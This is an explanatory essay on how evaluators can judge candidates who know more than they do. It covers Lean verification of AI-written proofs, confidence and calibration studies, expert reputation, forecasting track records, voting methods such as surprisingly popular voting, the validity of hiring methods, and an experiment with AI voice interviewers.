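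A human referee can miss a sign error in a long proof, and mathematicians have long relied on colleagues' results that they haven't checked themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this "trust bottleneck" as a reason for using Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. The central idea in *Lean*, MIT lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), is that a small trusted program, the kernel, checks untrusted proofs. The kernel confirms that each step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results, no matter who or what wrote the proof. Finding a proof can take decades, but checking one fully written in Lean is routine, just as it is easier to check that 89 × 97 = 8,633 than to find those factors.

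People can use Lean to check proofs they only partly understand. The mathematician Peter Scholze had doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with minor corrections. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team did so "without fully understanding the proof".

AI models have since widened the gap. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that an Anthropic model put a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean before Buzzard finished his own version. The model's proof is 13 million lines long, far too long for anyone to sensibly read, so people have to rely on Lean's kernel to check it.

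Lean itself can contain errors. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug that made Lean accept a very short, bogus proof of the same theorem. The developers have fixed it. Such bugs are a reason to check important proofs again with corrected software, but they are much easier to deal with than 13 million lines of unchecked argument.

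### What people still have to judge

None of the three papers that OpenAI withdrew came with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 45 per cent of the 722 papers did, but people should test AI-written code before relying on it, and by November nobody had systematically tested the code in OpenAI's release.

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement is what people meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, is that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2. If a careless author wrote only that such a pair exists, 3 and 5 would prove it, and Lean would accept the proof. Lean would also accept a proof that rests on a false axiom the author had added.

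Sometimes the code is about a different theorem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a social network for mathematicians, quotes Xena's count that of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. Someone who counted papers with Lean code would have overestimated how much the checker had confirmed.

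When a proof is written in Lean, the kernel checks the proof, and evaluators only have to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions. Judging whether the formal statement matches the intended one takes knowledge of the field, but usually much less than finding the proof. Lean therefore narrows the relevant capability gap between evaluators and candidates.

Committees also have to judge what a result is worth. On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof by an AI model that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), they added that the earlier human work the proof relies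 on had not received proper credit. A proof checker could not have detected the missing credit or determined that the result settles half of a famous prize problem.

Who did the work matters particularly when the aim is to choose a person. A checked proof is excellent evidence that a theorem is true, but weaker evidence that the person who submitted it is a good mathematician. Grundmann's Max, who gets his answers from a mathematician friend, could submit perfect proofs. He could now get them from an AI model instead.

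Even a large collection of correct proofs can be badly made. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists who are generally optimistic about AI warn against rushing to put all of mathematics into Lean. They think a poor effort would probably do lasting damage.

### Strategy, taste and the long run

Many candidates are valuable mainly for work that nobody can check this way. A company may hire a chief executive for her strategy, but directors often disagree about what would count as success, and they don't know how competitors will respond. Even in the game Geography, which had fixed rules and a definite winner, most people who couldn't solve it failed to recognise a winning move.

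Research taste, the ability to pick questions that will turn out to be worth answering, is also hard to demonstrate. Mathematicians had decided that Lech's conjecture was worth proving before OpenAI's model tried to prove it. If a candidate proposes a new question, a committee can't use a proof checker to judge whether the question is important. Later researchers may find out, but often only after the committee has had to choose a candidate.

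Long-run consequences have the same problem, because the information that would show whether a plan for the next 30 years is correct does not exist yet. Evaluators can still check parts of the plan, such as its arithmetic and its claims about the past, and an error there may be enough to reject it. This is part of the reasoning behind debate between AI models, in which each model tries to point out flaws that a weaker judge can check. The plan may still be bad even if the judge finds no flaw. Likewise, an AI model's ability to prove theorems beyond any mathematician's reach does not show that it can choose well which research to pursue, so evaluators need other evidence before they let it make that choice.

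## Do confidence, credentials, track records and votes reveal the better expert?

Evaluators who cannot check a candidate's work often rely on how confident she sounds, where she trained, what her colleagues think of her and whether she has been right before. They can also ask other people and count votes. Each of these proxies is useful under some conditions and misleading under others.

### Confident advisers

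Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One gave moderate probabilities that roughly fitted his results, and the other gave more extreme ones than his results justified. Both advisers called the same number of the 24 stocks correctly, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

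That assumption is reasonable until people learn that an adviser's confidence is misplaced. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) showed that people can abandon it quickly. In one experiment, described by The Psychologist, people judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from further experiments that people look for good calibration once they have evidence of it. Calibration here does not have Kitcher's meaning. It means that confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated adviser who says "70 per cent" is right about 70 per cent of the time.

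Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested when people rely on an adviser's confidence. Participants, mostly students, guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, and more accurate guesses gave them a better chance of a cash prize. They then saw a fictional adviser's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers told participants that the advisers had seen full-body photographs, so participants had good reason to think the advisers knew more. Some advisers were 95 per cent confident on average and others 30 per cent, and each group included advisers who were always right and advisers who were always wrong.

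When participants learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, they followed accurate advisers more closely than inaccurate ones, and the adviser's confidence made no clear difference. They rated advisers who were confident and wrong the least credible. Without feedback, participants could not tell whether the advice was right, and its accuracy did not affect how closely they followed it. On average, they moved 93 per cent of the way from their own estimate to a confident adviser's, but only 60 per cent of the way to an unconfident one's.

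Another group could spend the lottery tickets they were earning on feedback. Their position was closer to a committee's, because testing a candidate takes time and money. Among people with an unconfident adviser, 53 per cent bought feedback at least once, compared with 35 per cent of those with a confident one. A candidate's confidence can therefore do harm both by swaying evaluators who haven't checked and by making them less likely to check.

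Candidates also have a motive to exaggerate, much like the advisers in the experiments reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*. Overconfidence helped those advisers sell their advice, and they became more overconfident when they had to compete for customers.

Even sincere confidence can mislead. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who had never spoken to each other and took the more confident partner's answer. This worked well on questions that most people got right, but it did worse than the better partner alone when most people were wrong, because people felt surest about the answers that most others also gave. A candidate who is right when nearly everyone else is wrong may therefore sound less sure than those who disagree with her.

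In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that reflective thinkers rated moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation left little uncertainty. A committee could choose reflective members, but it would learn more by asking candidates for probabilities and later checking them against what happens.

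### Reputation among experts

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether experts see through a confident manner. They held six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 people who worked in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity, ranging from relative novices to people with decades of experience. Each participant briefly described their training and career, and then everyone privately rated how well they and the others would do on factual questions about their field. They answered five to ten such questions, discussed the answers and answered again.

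The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. Their self-ratings correlated 0.85 with the ratings others in their group gave them, even though some groups consisted mostly of strangers who had heard one another speak for only about a minute. In every workshop, people with more years of experience received higher ratings.

These ratings of reputation predicted performance poorly, though they may not have been worthless. Their validity after discussion ranged from −0.12 to 0.47 and was not statistically significant in any workshop. However, no workshop had more than 25 people, so a weak relationship would usually have gone undetected. Averaging the six results, with more weight on larger workshops, gives a validity of about 0.18 both before and after discussion. A committee using such ratings to choose among ten candidates would appoint someone about 0.28 standard deviations above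 average (0.18 × 1.54). Tests of five to ten questions also measure knowledge crudely, which lowers the measured validity.

Formal status was no better a guide to accuracy among the 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. Accuracy did not clearly differ by title, age or type of employer, although people who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated. Most participants in both studies already worked in the field, so credentials may still separate experts from laypeople, even if they are little help in choosing between two experts. Burgman and colleagues concluded that testing people is the only way to find the accurate ones.

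### What a forecasting record shows

The Good Judgment Project, a research team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, did this on a large scale. Thousands of questions could be used for such a test, as long as everyone can later agree on the answer. *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues, 2019), which reanalysed some of the forecasts, reports that one first-year question was whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011.

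An evaluator can score a forecast like this without knowing anything about Serbia. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 standing for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Someone who gave a 70 per cent chance has an error of 0.09 if the event happens (0.3 × 0.3) and 0.49 if it doesn't (0.7 × 0.7). Lower scores are better, and squaring the difference heavily penalises forecasters who are confident and wrong.

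According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the project put the top 2 per cent of its forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters" after the first year, and these teams then outperformed all the other groups. If luck had contributed to their first-year scores, their lead should have shrunk through regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues (2015) report in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that the lead did not shrink in either of the next two years, over hundreds of questions on many topics.

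This is strong evidence that some people forecast better than others and that a track record can identify them. It is weaker evidence about how much of their later lead the record predicted, because the project also gave the superforecasters excellent teammates. Mellers and colleagues describe them as "partly discovered and partly created". *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that training in probability and membership of a team that shared information predicted accuracy, as did ability, open-mindedness and frequent updating of forecasts. An employer who hires a superforecaster away from her team may not get the same results.

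Track records also have to be long. Suppose one candidate is right on 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions and another on 60 per cent, independently. After 20 questions, the better candidate will be ahead only about 69 per cent of the time and behind about 20 per cent. After 100 questions, she will be ahead about 92 per cent of the time. Few candidates for senior jobs have made 100 decisions with clear outcomes.

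The candidates should also have answered the same questions. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) notes that in the tournament, even forecasters from rival research groups worked on an identical set. Outside tournaments, a top scientist who attempts only very hard problems can have a worse record than a mediocre one who picks easy problems, as Huang points out in *Track Records*. Huang also could not score a chemist's record herself, because she would not know which of the chemist's past beliefs were true.

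A computer model suggests that asking other experts whom to trust can fail even if everyone's record is public and correctly scored. In the model, simulated scientists estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round they toss the coin, and everyone can see how well each scientist has predicted the tosses so far. In one version, the scientists judge who is reliable but form their own beliefs from their own tosses. In the other, they also adopt some of the beliefs of those with the best records. These scientists end up less accurate and worse at recognising the real experts among them, because they converge too early on the opinions of a few people. The model is highly simplified, but it gives committees a reason to prefer forecasts that candidates made before they heard one another's.

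### When a majority is wiser than its members

A committee without a good record to go on can pool its members' opinions. The usual argument for doing so is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters choose between two options, judge independently and are each right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. If they are each right less than half the time, a majority is *less* reliable than one voter. For a vote on which of two candidates is better:

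| Number of voters | Majority right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The figures for eleven voters come from adding up the chances that six, seven or more of them are right.

The situation in the right-hand column also occurs in practice. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked art professionals to guess the market prices of 90 twentieth-century works. Most works are cheap, so the professionals were reluctant to call any one expensive. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of putting it above $30,000, and a majority of the panel did so only 10 per cent of the time. A panel looking for an exceptional candidate could make the same mistake,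 since most candidates are not exceptional.

Shared errors limit how often a majority is right, even when its members are usually right. Suppose each member is right 80 per cent of the time on two thirds of questions, but a common misconception reduces this to 20 per cent on the rest. Each member is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority of eleven such members is right about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if their errors were independent, and a larger committee cannot exceed 67 per cent.

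A committee's majority can also outvote its best member. If one of eleven members is right 90 per cent of the time and the other ten 60 per cent, the majority is right about 81 per cent of the time. The committee would be right more often if it could identify her and let her decide. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* describes earlier research in which pooling decisions beat the best individual when people were similarly able, but not when their abilities differed widely.

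### Do a guru's followers count?

Goldman used a short calculation to support his claim that a guru's followers add no evidence. Suppose a guru endorses a claim 80 per cent of the time if it is true and 20 per cent of the time if it is false. His endorsement is four times as likely if the claim is true, so a novice who gave the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true should now put the odds at 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If a second person agrees, the novice should multiply those odds by how much more likely that person is to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

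| Second person | Agrees when the guru is right | Agrees when the guru is wrong | Odds multiply by | Novice's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 1 | 80% |
| Follower who sometimes forgets to agree | 80% | 80% | 1 | 80% |
| Colleague who checks his reasons | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 86% |
| Independent expert as good as the guru | 80% | 20% | 4 | 94% |

Goldman calls the forgetful follower a "non-discriminating reflector". A second person's agreement counts only if that person would sometimes have caught the guru's mistake, through separate research or by looking for objections to his argument. Goldman thinks that scientists often do enough of this for near-unanimous agreement to count. But when experts are split, the smaller camp may be more reliable and more independent. He would not tell a novice to believe creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary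 scientists.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. He offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Followers could provide evidence at least through their choice of whom to follow. If people pick the more reliable of two gurus 60 per cent of the time, and each chooses independently, Condorcet's theorem applies to their choice. A large following would be evidence that the guru is reliable, even if his followers never check anything he says afterwards.

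But people rarely choose gurus independently. Coady draws on economists' work on information cascades, in which people see what others have chosen and disregard their own evidence. Suppose several employers consider a candidate in turn, and each forms a private impression that is right 60 per cent of the time. If the first two reject him, the third may reasonably reject him too, even if she liked him, because two impressions outweigh one. Every later employer is in the same position. The twentieth sees nineteen rejections, but only the first two are evidence about the candidate. Before a committee counts offers, prizes or references, it should find out how many of the people who gave them judged the candidate independently.

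### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and colleagues devised a voting method that can find the right answer when most voters are wrong, without anyone having to know which voters are experts. They illustrate it with the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but a minority know that the capital is Harrisburg.

1. Everyone answers yes or no. Suppose 60 per cent say yes.
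2. Everyone also predicts what share of people will say yes. People who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know about Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, because they know why others will get it wrong. Suppose the average prediction is 75 per cent.
3. The organiser compares the two figures. "Yes" got 60 per cent when people expected 75, and "no" got 40 when they expected 25.
4. The winner is the answer that did better than people predicted, which is "no".

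Asking voters how confident they are cannot always replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues prove this with a model of two questions that produce identical votes and identical levels of confidence, but have opposite correct answers. The predictions in the table follow from their model:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia, South Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Share saying it is the state capital | 67% | 67% |
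| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share saying yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No (correct) | Yes (correct) |

Any formula that used only the votes and the confidence would have to give both questions the same answer.

The researchers tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. Overall, it made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted close votes, so the method had less chance to overturn the majority. For art, it in effect classed a work as expensive if about a quarter of the panel said it was, instead of half.

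Prelec and colleagues suggest using the method for panel decisions about scientific or artistic merit, where nobody may ever learn the right answer. A selection committee could vote between two finalists and predict the vote. With more candidates, it could use one of two extensions. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to rankings, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) extends it to cases where each voter ranks only some of the options. *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* (2024) found that a good model of real data needs more groups than just experts and non-experts.

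The method can only bring out knowledge that some voters have. If all the available evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer will be wrong. Voters can also cheat by predicting little support for their favourite so that its actual support looks surprising, although Prelec and colleagues describe a scoring system that rewards honesty. The mathematical guarantee also applies to large groups, while committees are small.

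### Agreement with other people

A different method judges people instead of answers. Kurvers and colleagues gave a simple reason why accurate people should agree with others more often. If two people answer yes-or-no questions independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If one is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, then:

expected agreement = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

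Suppose an employer gives several candidates the same cases to decide, and the typical candidate is right 70 per cent of the time. A candidate who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with a typical one on 66 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). One who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree on only 54 per cent. The employer can therefore work out each candidate's average rate of agreement with the others and choose the one with the highest average, even if she doesn't know the answer to any of the cases.

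Kurvers and colleagues tested this on existing data in which the correct answers were known:

| People | Cases | Correlation between agreement and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 101 radiologists | 155 mammograms | 0.56 |
| 40 dermatologists | 108 skin lesions | 0.83 |
| 90 forecasters | 94 geopolitical events | 0.84 |
| 99 members of the public | 1,000 questions about which of two cities is larger | 0.84 |

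These correlations are far higher than the validity of the peer ratings in Burgman's workshops, and 20 to 30 cases per person were enough to identify the better performers reliably. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Burgman's participants judged one another from a brief introduction and answered only a handful of questions. Still, a committee may learn more from a short set of cases than from candidates' accounts of their careers.

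If the typical candidate is right less than half the time, the method favours less accurate candidates. For example, if the typical candidate is right 40 per cent of the time, a candidate who is right 90 per cent of the time agrees with them on 42 per cent of cases, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time agrees on 48 per cent. Kurvers and colleagues think that people are more often right than wrong on most yes-or-no problems. But in their data, agreement was associated with accuracy only on cases that the majority got right. Candidates who knew about the method could also give the answers they expected others to give.

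### The lone dissenter

Both methods are least reliable when one person is right and everyone else is wrong, which is when a committee most needs to recognise the better expert.

Suppose candidates answer 100 questions, and all but one of them give the same wrong answers to 20 and get the other 80 right. The remaining candidate gets all 100 right, so she agrees with the others on only 80, while they agree with one another on all 100. Decision similarity ranks her last, even though the typical candidate is right far more than half the time. The same problem arose in the matching model, where an evaluator preferred a candidate who shared her mistakes. A related method in *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) looks for a cluster of people who agree with one another unusually often, because experts tend to give the same correct answers. It can find a minority of experts but not a lone expert,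 because a cluster needs more than one person.

The surprisingly popular vote can let a lone dissenter overrule the majority, whether the dissenter is right or wrong. In a committee of eleven, one vote is 9 per cent of the total, so the dissenter's answer wins if the members predict, on average, that 5 per cent will dissent, and loses if they predict 10 per cent. Suppose the majority view is correct and each member has a 5 per cent chance of voting the wrong way by accident. At least one of the eleven will do so about 43 per cent of the time, and if the members had predicted 5 per cent dissent, the method would then overturn the correct answer.

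A committee therefore can't learn much about a lone dissenter by counting and comparing opinions. She may be able to demonstrate that she is right, as the only correct member did in some of the groups that solved the puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick. If she can't, and the committee can wait for the results, it can ask for predictions on points where she disagrees with everyone else. Ten such yes-or-no predictions are more informative than a hundred on which they all agree. If she were guessing, she would get nine or more of the ten right about 1 per cent of the time.

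## How well do employers predict who will perform best?

Psychologists have studied employers' choices for more than a century, so hiring is probably the best-documented case of evaluators predicting how good a candidate will be. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter combined the results of many earlier studies to rank selection methods. Work samples, in which a candidate does part of the job, came first, with a validity of 0.54. Structured interviews and tests of general cognitive ability followed at 0.51, and unstructured interviews had a respectable 0.38. Schmidt and Hunter treated cognitive ability as the central predictor and listed how much each other method added to it. Other researchers have cited their ranking thousands of times.

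### Why the estimates fell

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that many of these figures were too high, typically by 0.10 to 0.20, because they had been overcorrected for range restriction. Range restriction shrinks a correlation when it is measured only among people an employer has already selected.

Researchers test a selection method in two main ways. In a predictive study, they test applicants and later measure how well those who were hired perform. They can compare how widely scores varied among applicants and among hires, and correct for the difference, which is often large. In a concurrent study, they test people who already work for the employer. These employees were hired some other way, so their scores usually vary nearly as much as applicants' would, and little correction is necessary. About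 80 per cent of studies are concurrent, but earlier reviews applied the large correction from predictive studies to all studies.

For example, suppose a test correlates 0.25 with performance among current employees. If applicants' scores were spread 1.5 times as widely as employees', the standard formula would raise the estimated correlation to 0.36. But if applicants' scores were spread no more widely than employees', 0.25 was right and 0.36 is too high.

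The table compares the 1998 estimates with the revised ones in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Empirically keyed biodata are questionnaires about a candidate's past, scored by which answers went with good performance among earlier employees. The last column applies the formula for choosing the highest-rated of ten candidates (validity × 1.54).

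| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Validity is lower than this in about one setting in ten | Expected performance of the one chosen (standard deviations above average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Empirically keyed biodata | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
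| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 | 0.11 |

The estimate for cognitive ability may still be too high for modern jobs. Schmidt and Hunter's data on it were at least 50 years old and came mostly from manufacturing. A review of 113 studies from this century found a lower validity of 0.23, perhaps because more people now work in teams and employers count cooperation as part of performance.

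Employers can do better by combining methods. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the best-weighted combination of six common methods, including structured interviews, biodata and cognitive tests, would have a validity of 0.61, or 0.56 without cognitive tests.

Critics have mainly objected that range restriction can also be large among current employees, as Oh, Le and Roth argued in 2023. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* adds that employers dismiss poor performers, promote excellent ones out of the job, and lose top candidates who turn down offers. All of this narrows the range of people left to study.

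Sackett and colleagues accept that this can happen, but say the effect is large only if the method the employer originally used correlates very strongly with the one under study (about 0.70 or more) and the employer hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. They think few studies meet both conditions. In a separate reply, *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues favour correcting whenever researchers have the necessary information about applicants, but say researchers usually lack it.

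The dispute matters most for cognitive tests. Critics cite evidence that employees' test scores vary only about 70 per cent as much as applicants' do. Correcting for that would raise the tests' figure from 0.31 to about 0.42, level with structured interviews. The same correction would raise the figure for unstructured interviews only from 0.19 to about 0.27. The order at the top of the table is therefore uncertain, but unstructured interviews do badly on either side's assumptions.

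### What structure changes

In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. A fully structured interview differs in four ways:

1. **The same questions.** Every candidate answers the same questions, drawn from an analysis of the job, such as "Tell me about a time when a project fell behind." Any differences between the answers then come from the candidates and not from the questions.
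2. **Anchored rating scales.** Before meeting anyone, the employer writes down what a poor, an adequate and an excellent answer to each question would contain. Interviewers compare each answer with these descriptions, so they don't each need a private standard.
3. **Separate scoring.** Interviewers score each answer on its own, before they hear their colleagues' opinions. A charming first answer then has less influence on the score for the fifth.
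4. **Combination by formula.** The employer adds up the scores with weights fixed in advance.

The third step can matter a lot. If three interviewers' ratings each have a validity of 0.4 and their errors are independent, the average rating has a validity of about 0.60. If the interviewers talk first and influence one another until their ratings correlate 0.6, the average has a validity of only about 0.47.

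The second step does the most to help evaluators who know less than the candidate. A charity hiring its first accountant could pay an outside accountant to write the questions and describe good answers. Its trustees could then score candidates much better than they could unaided. But a candidate who knows more than the person who wrote the scale may give an excellent answer that the scale doesn't include. Interviewers who apply the scale literally will mark that answer down, just as the grader in the matching model marked down answers that differed from her own.

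The gap between 0.42 and 0.19 is an average over many interviews and doesn't show how much each step contributes. The validity of structured interviews also varies widely, from below 0.18 in a tenth of settings to above 0.66 in another tenth. An article from SIOP, the professional society for psychologists who study work, calls for research into why some structured interviews are so much better than others.

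### Interviews with random answers

In 1979, the Texas legislature forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more students, which gave researchers a rare chance to follow rejected candidates. The school took applicants it had first rejected, largely because of their unstructured interviews. Through medical school and one postgraduate year, these students did about as well as the others in their academic and clinical work, and were about as likely to drop out. The interviews had apparently not helped the school choose between these two groups, although 50 students is a small sample and the interviews might still have identified weaker applicants further down the list.

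*Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) recounts this case and then tests whether interviews can make predictions worse. In the study, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's average grade for a particular term. The researchers also gave the interviewers the student's previous average and told them it was the best statistical predictor. Most of the interviewers then predicted a second student's grades from background information alone.

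Some interviewees secretly switched to random answers halfway through. Their interviewers could only ask questions with two possible answers, and the interviewees chose between them using a code based on the first letters of the question's last two words. These interviews went much like the others. Afterwards, these interviewers were at least as likely as those who had heard only honest answers to agree that they had learned something useful for predicting grades.

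Predictions of students' grades correlated 0.31 with their actual grades with an interview and 0.61 without one. Predicting that each student would repeat their previous average would have reached 0.65. Dana and colleagues think the interviews supplied so much irrelevant detail that people paid less attention to the previous average, the one piece of evidence that mattered. They also think interviewers can make sense of almost anything they hear. In a real job interview they describe, a panel member admired how composed a candidate was after arriving 25 minutes late, but she was composed because she had the wrong start time and thought she was early.

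The harm did not appear in a second study, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews. Their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26), partly because previous grades were a weaker guide for this group of interviewees. The first study had only five interviewees and the second had eight, so one or two unusual students could have affected the results considerably. It is safer to conclude that the interviews did not help than that interviews generally do harm. The evaluators and candidates were students at the same university, so a capability gap did not cause the poor predictions.

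Even so, when the researchers described the experiment to 169 other students, 57 per cent said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview.

### Formulas and managers' discretion

After testing and interviewing candidates, most employers combine the results holistically, meaning that people weigh the evidence in their heads or discuss it until they agree. The alternative is to apply the same formula to every candidate. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared the two approaches across 17 studies in which the experts had at least roughly the same information as the formula.

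| Outcome predicted | Validity of formula | Validity of holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Career advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information than the formula used. Kuncel and colleagues attribute their poorer results partly to inconsistency. An expert may give great weight to past achievements for one candidate and little for the next, and these adjustments usually make predictions less accurate. Earlier researchers had found that a formula using an expert's own average weights tends to predict better than the expert.

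The evidence on job performance comes from only nine samples, some of them unpublished. Formulas also predict better on the data researchers used to fit them than on new candidates. Under the strictest adjustment for this, their advantage disappeared for two of the outcomes in the review. Experts sometimes predict better than formulas. In one study of 38 students, academic staff's ratings had a validity of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for the formula.

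A less expert committee can still use experts' knowledge by applying a formula. It can take the weights from published research or average the weights that several experts recommend. The weights don't need to be exact, because moderate changes barely affect the predictions. Getting people to keep using a formula is harder. Neumann et al. (2021) found that brief training made people use one more often and predict more accurately, but only temporarily.

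Managers might still be right to overrule a test if they notice something it has missed. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined this at 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed in their jobs about 25 per cent longer. This mattered because half of all workers who left did so within 99 days, much of which they spent in paid training.

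The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant over another with a better colour. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those workers should have stayed longer.

The study was not randomised, and the researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all declined would appear to have ignored the test. They compared managers at the same location and controlled for the pool of applicants, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Staying in a job is also different from doing it well, and where the firms recorded output, green workers produced no more per hour than red ones. But managers who made more exceptions did not get more productive workers to make up for the shorter stays.

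Hoffman and colleagues say that these managers were "biased or mistaken", but cannot tell which from their data. Managers who misjudge applicants need better information, while those who knowingly choose a weaker one may need less discretion.

### AI interviewers

Employers can now have an AI model interview candidates and leave the judging to people. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The company received about 70,000 applications and randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The agent used the same interview guide as the human recruiters and could adapt its follow-up questions. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

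Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73 per cent of the applicants interviewed by the AI agent and 8.70 per cent of those interviewed by people, a relative increase of 12 per cent. The share of applicants who started work and were still employed a month later was 17 per cent higher. Much of that increase came from the additional offers. But among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were also 6 per cent more likely to be employed after a month. If the recruiters had merely lowered their standards, the people they hired should have been more likely to leave. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026), an updated version of the paper, reports no fall in productivity either.

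They think the AI agent helped by being more consistent, while still responding to what each applicant said. Its interviews covered more topics on average and drew out more of the information that recruiters use. Another possible explanation is that recruiters judge applicants differently when they haven't met them. Recruiters had conducted the human interviews they assessed, but had played no part in the AI interviews. They did give less weight to the interview and more to the language test when an AI agent had done the interviewing.

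According to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, about 60 per cent of the company's recruiters who were surveyed had predicted that the AI interviews would be of lower quality, and about half had predicted worse retention. Most of these experienced interviewers underrated the AI as a candidate for their own work. They may not have wanted it to succeed, but a survey cannot show how much that affected their forecasts.

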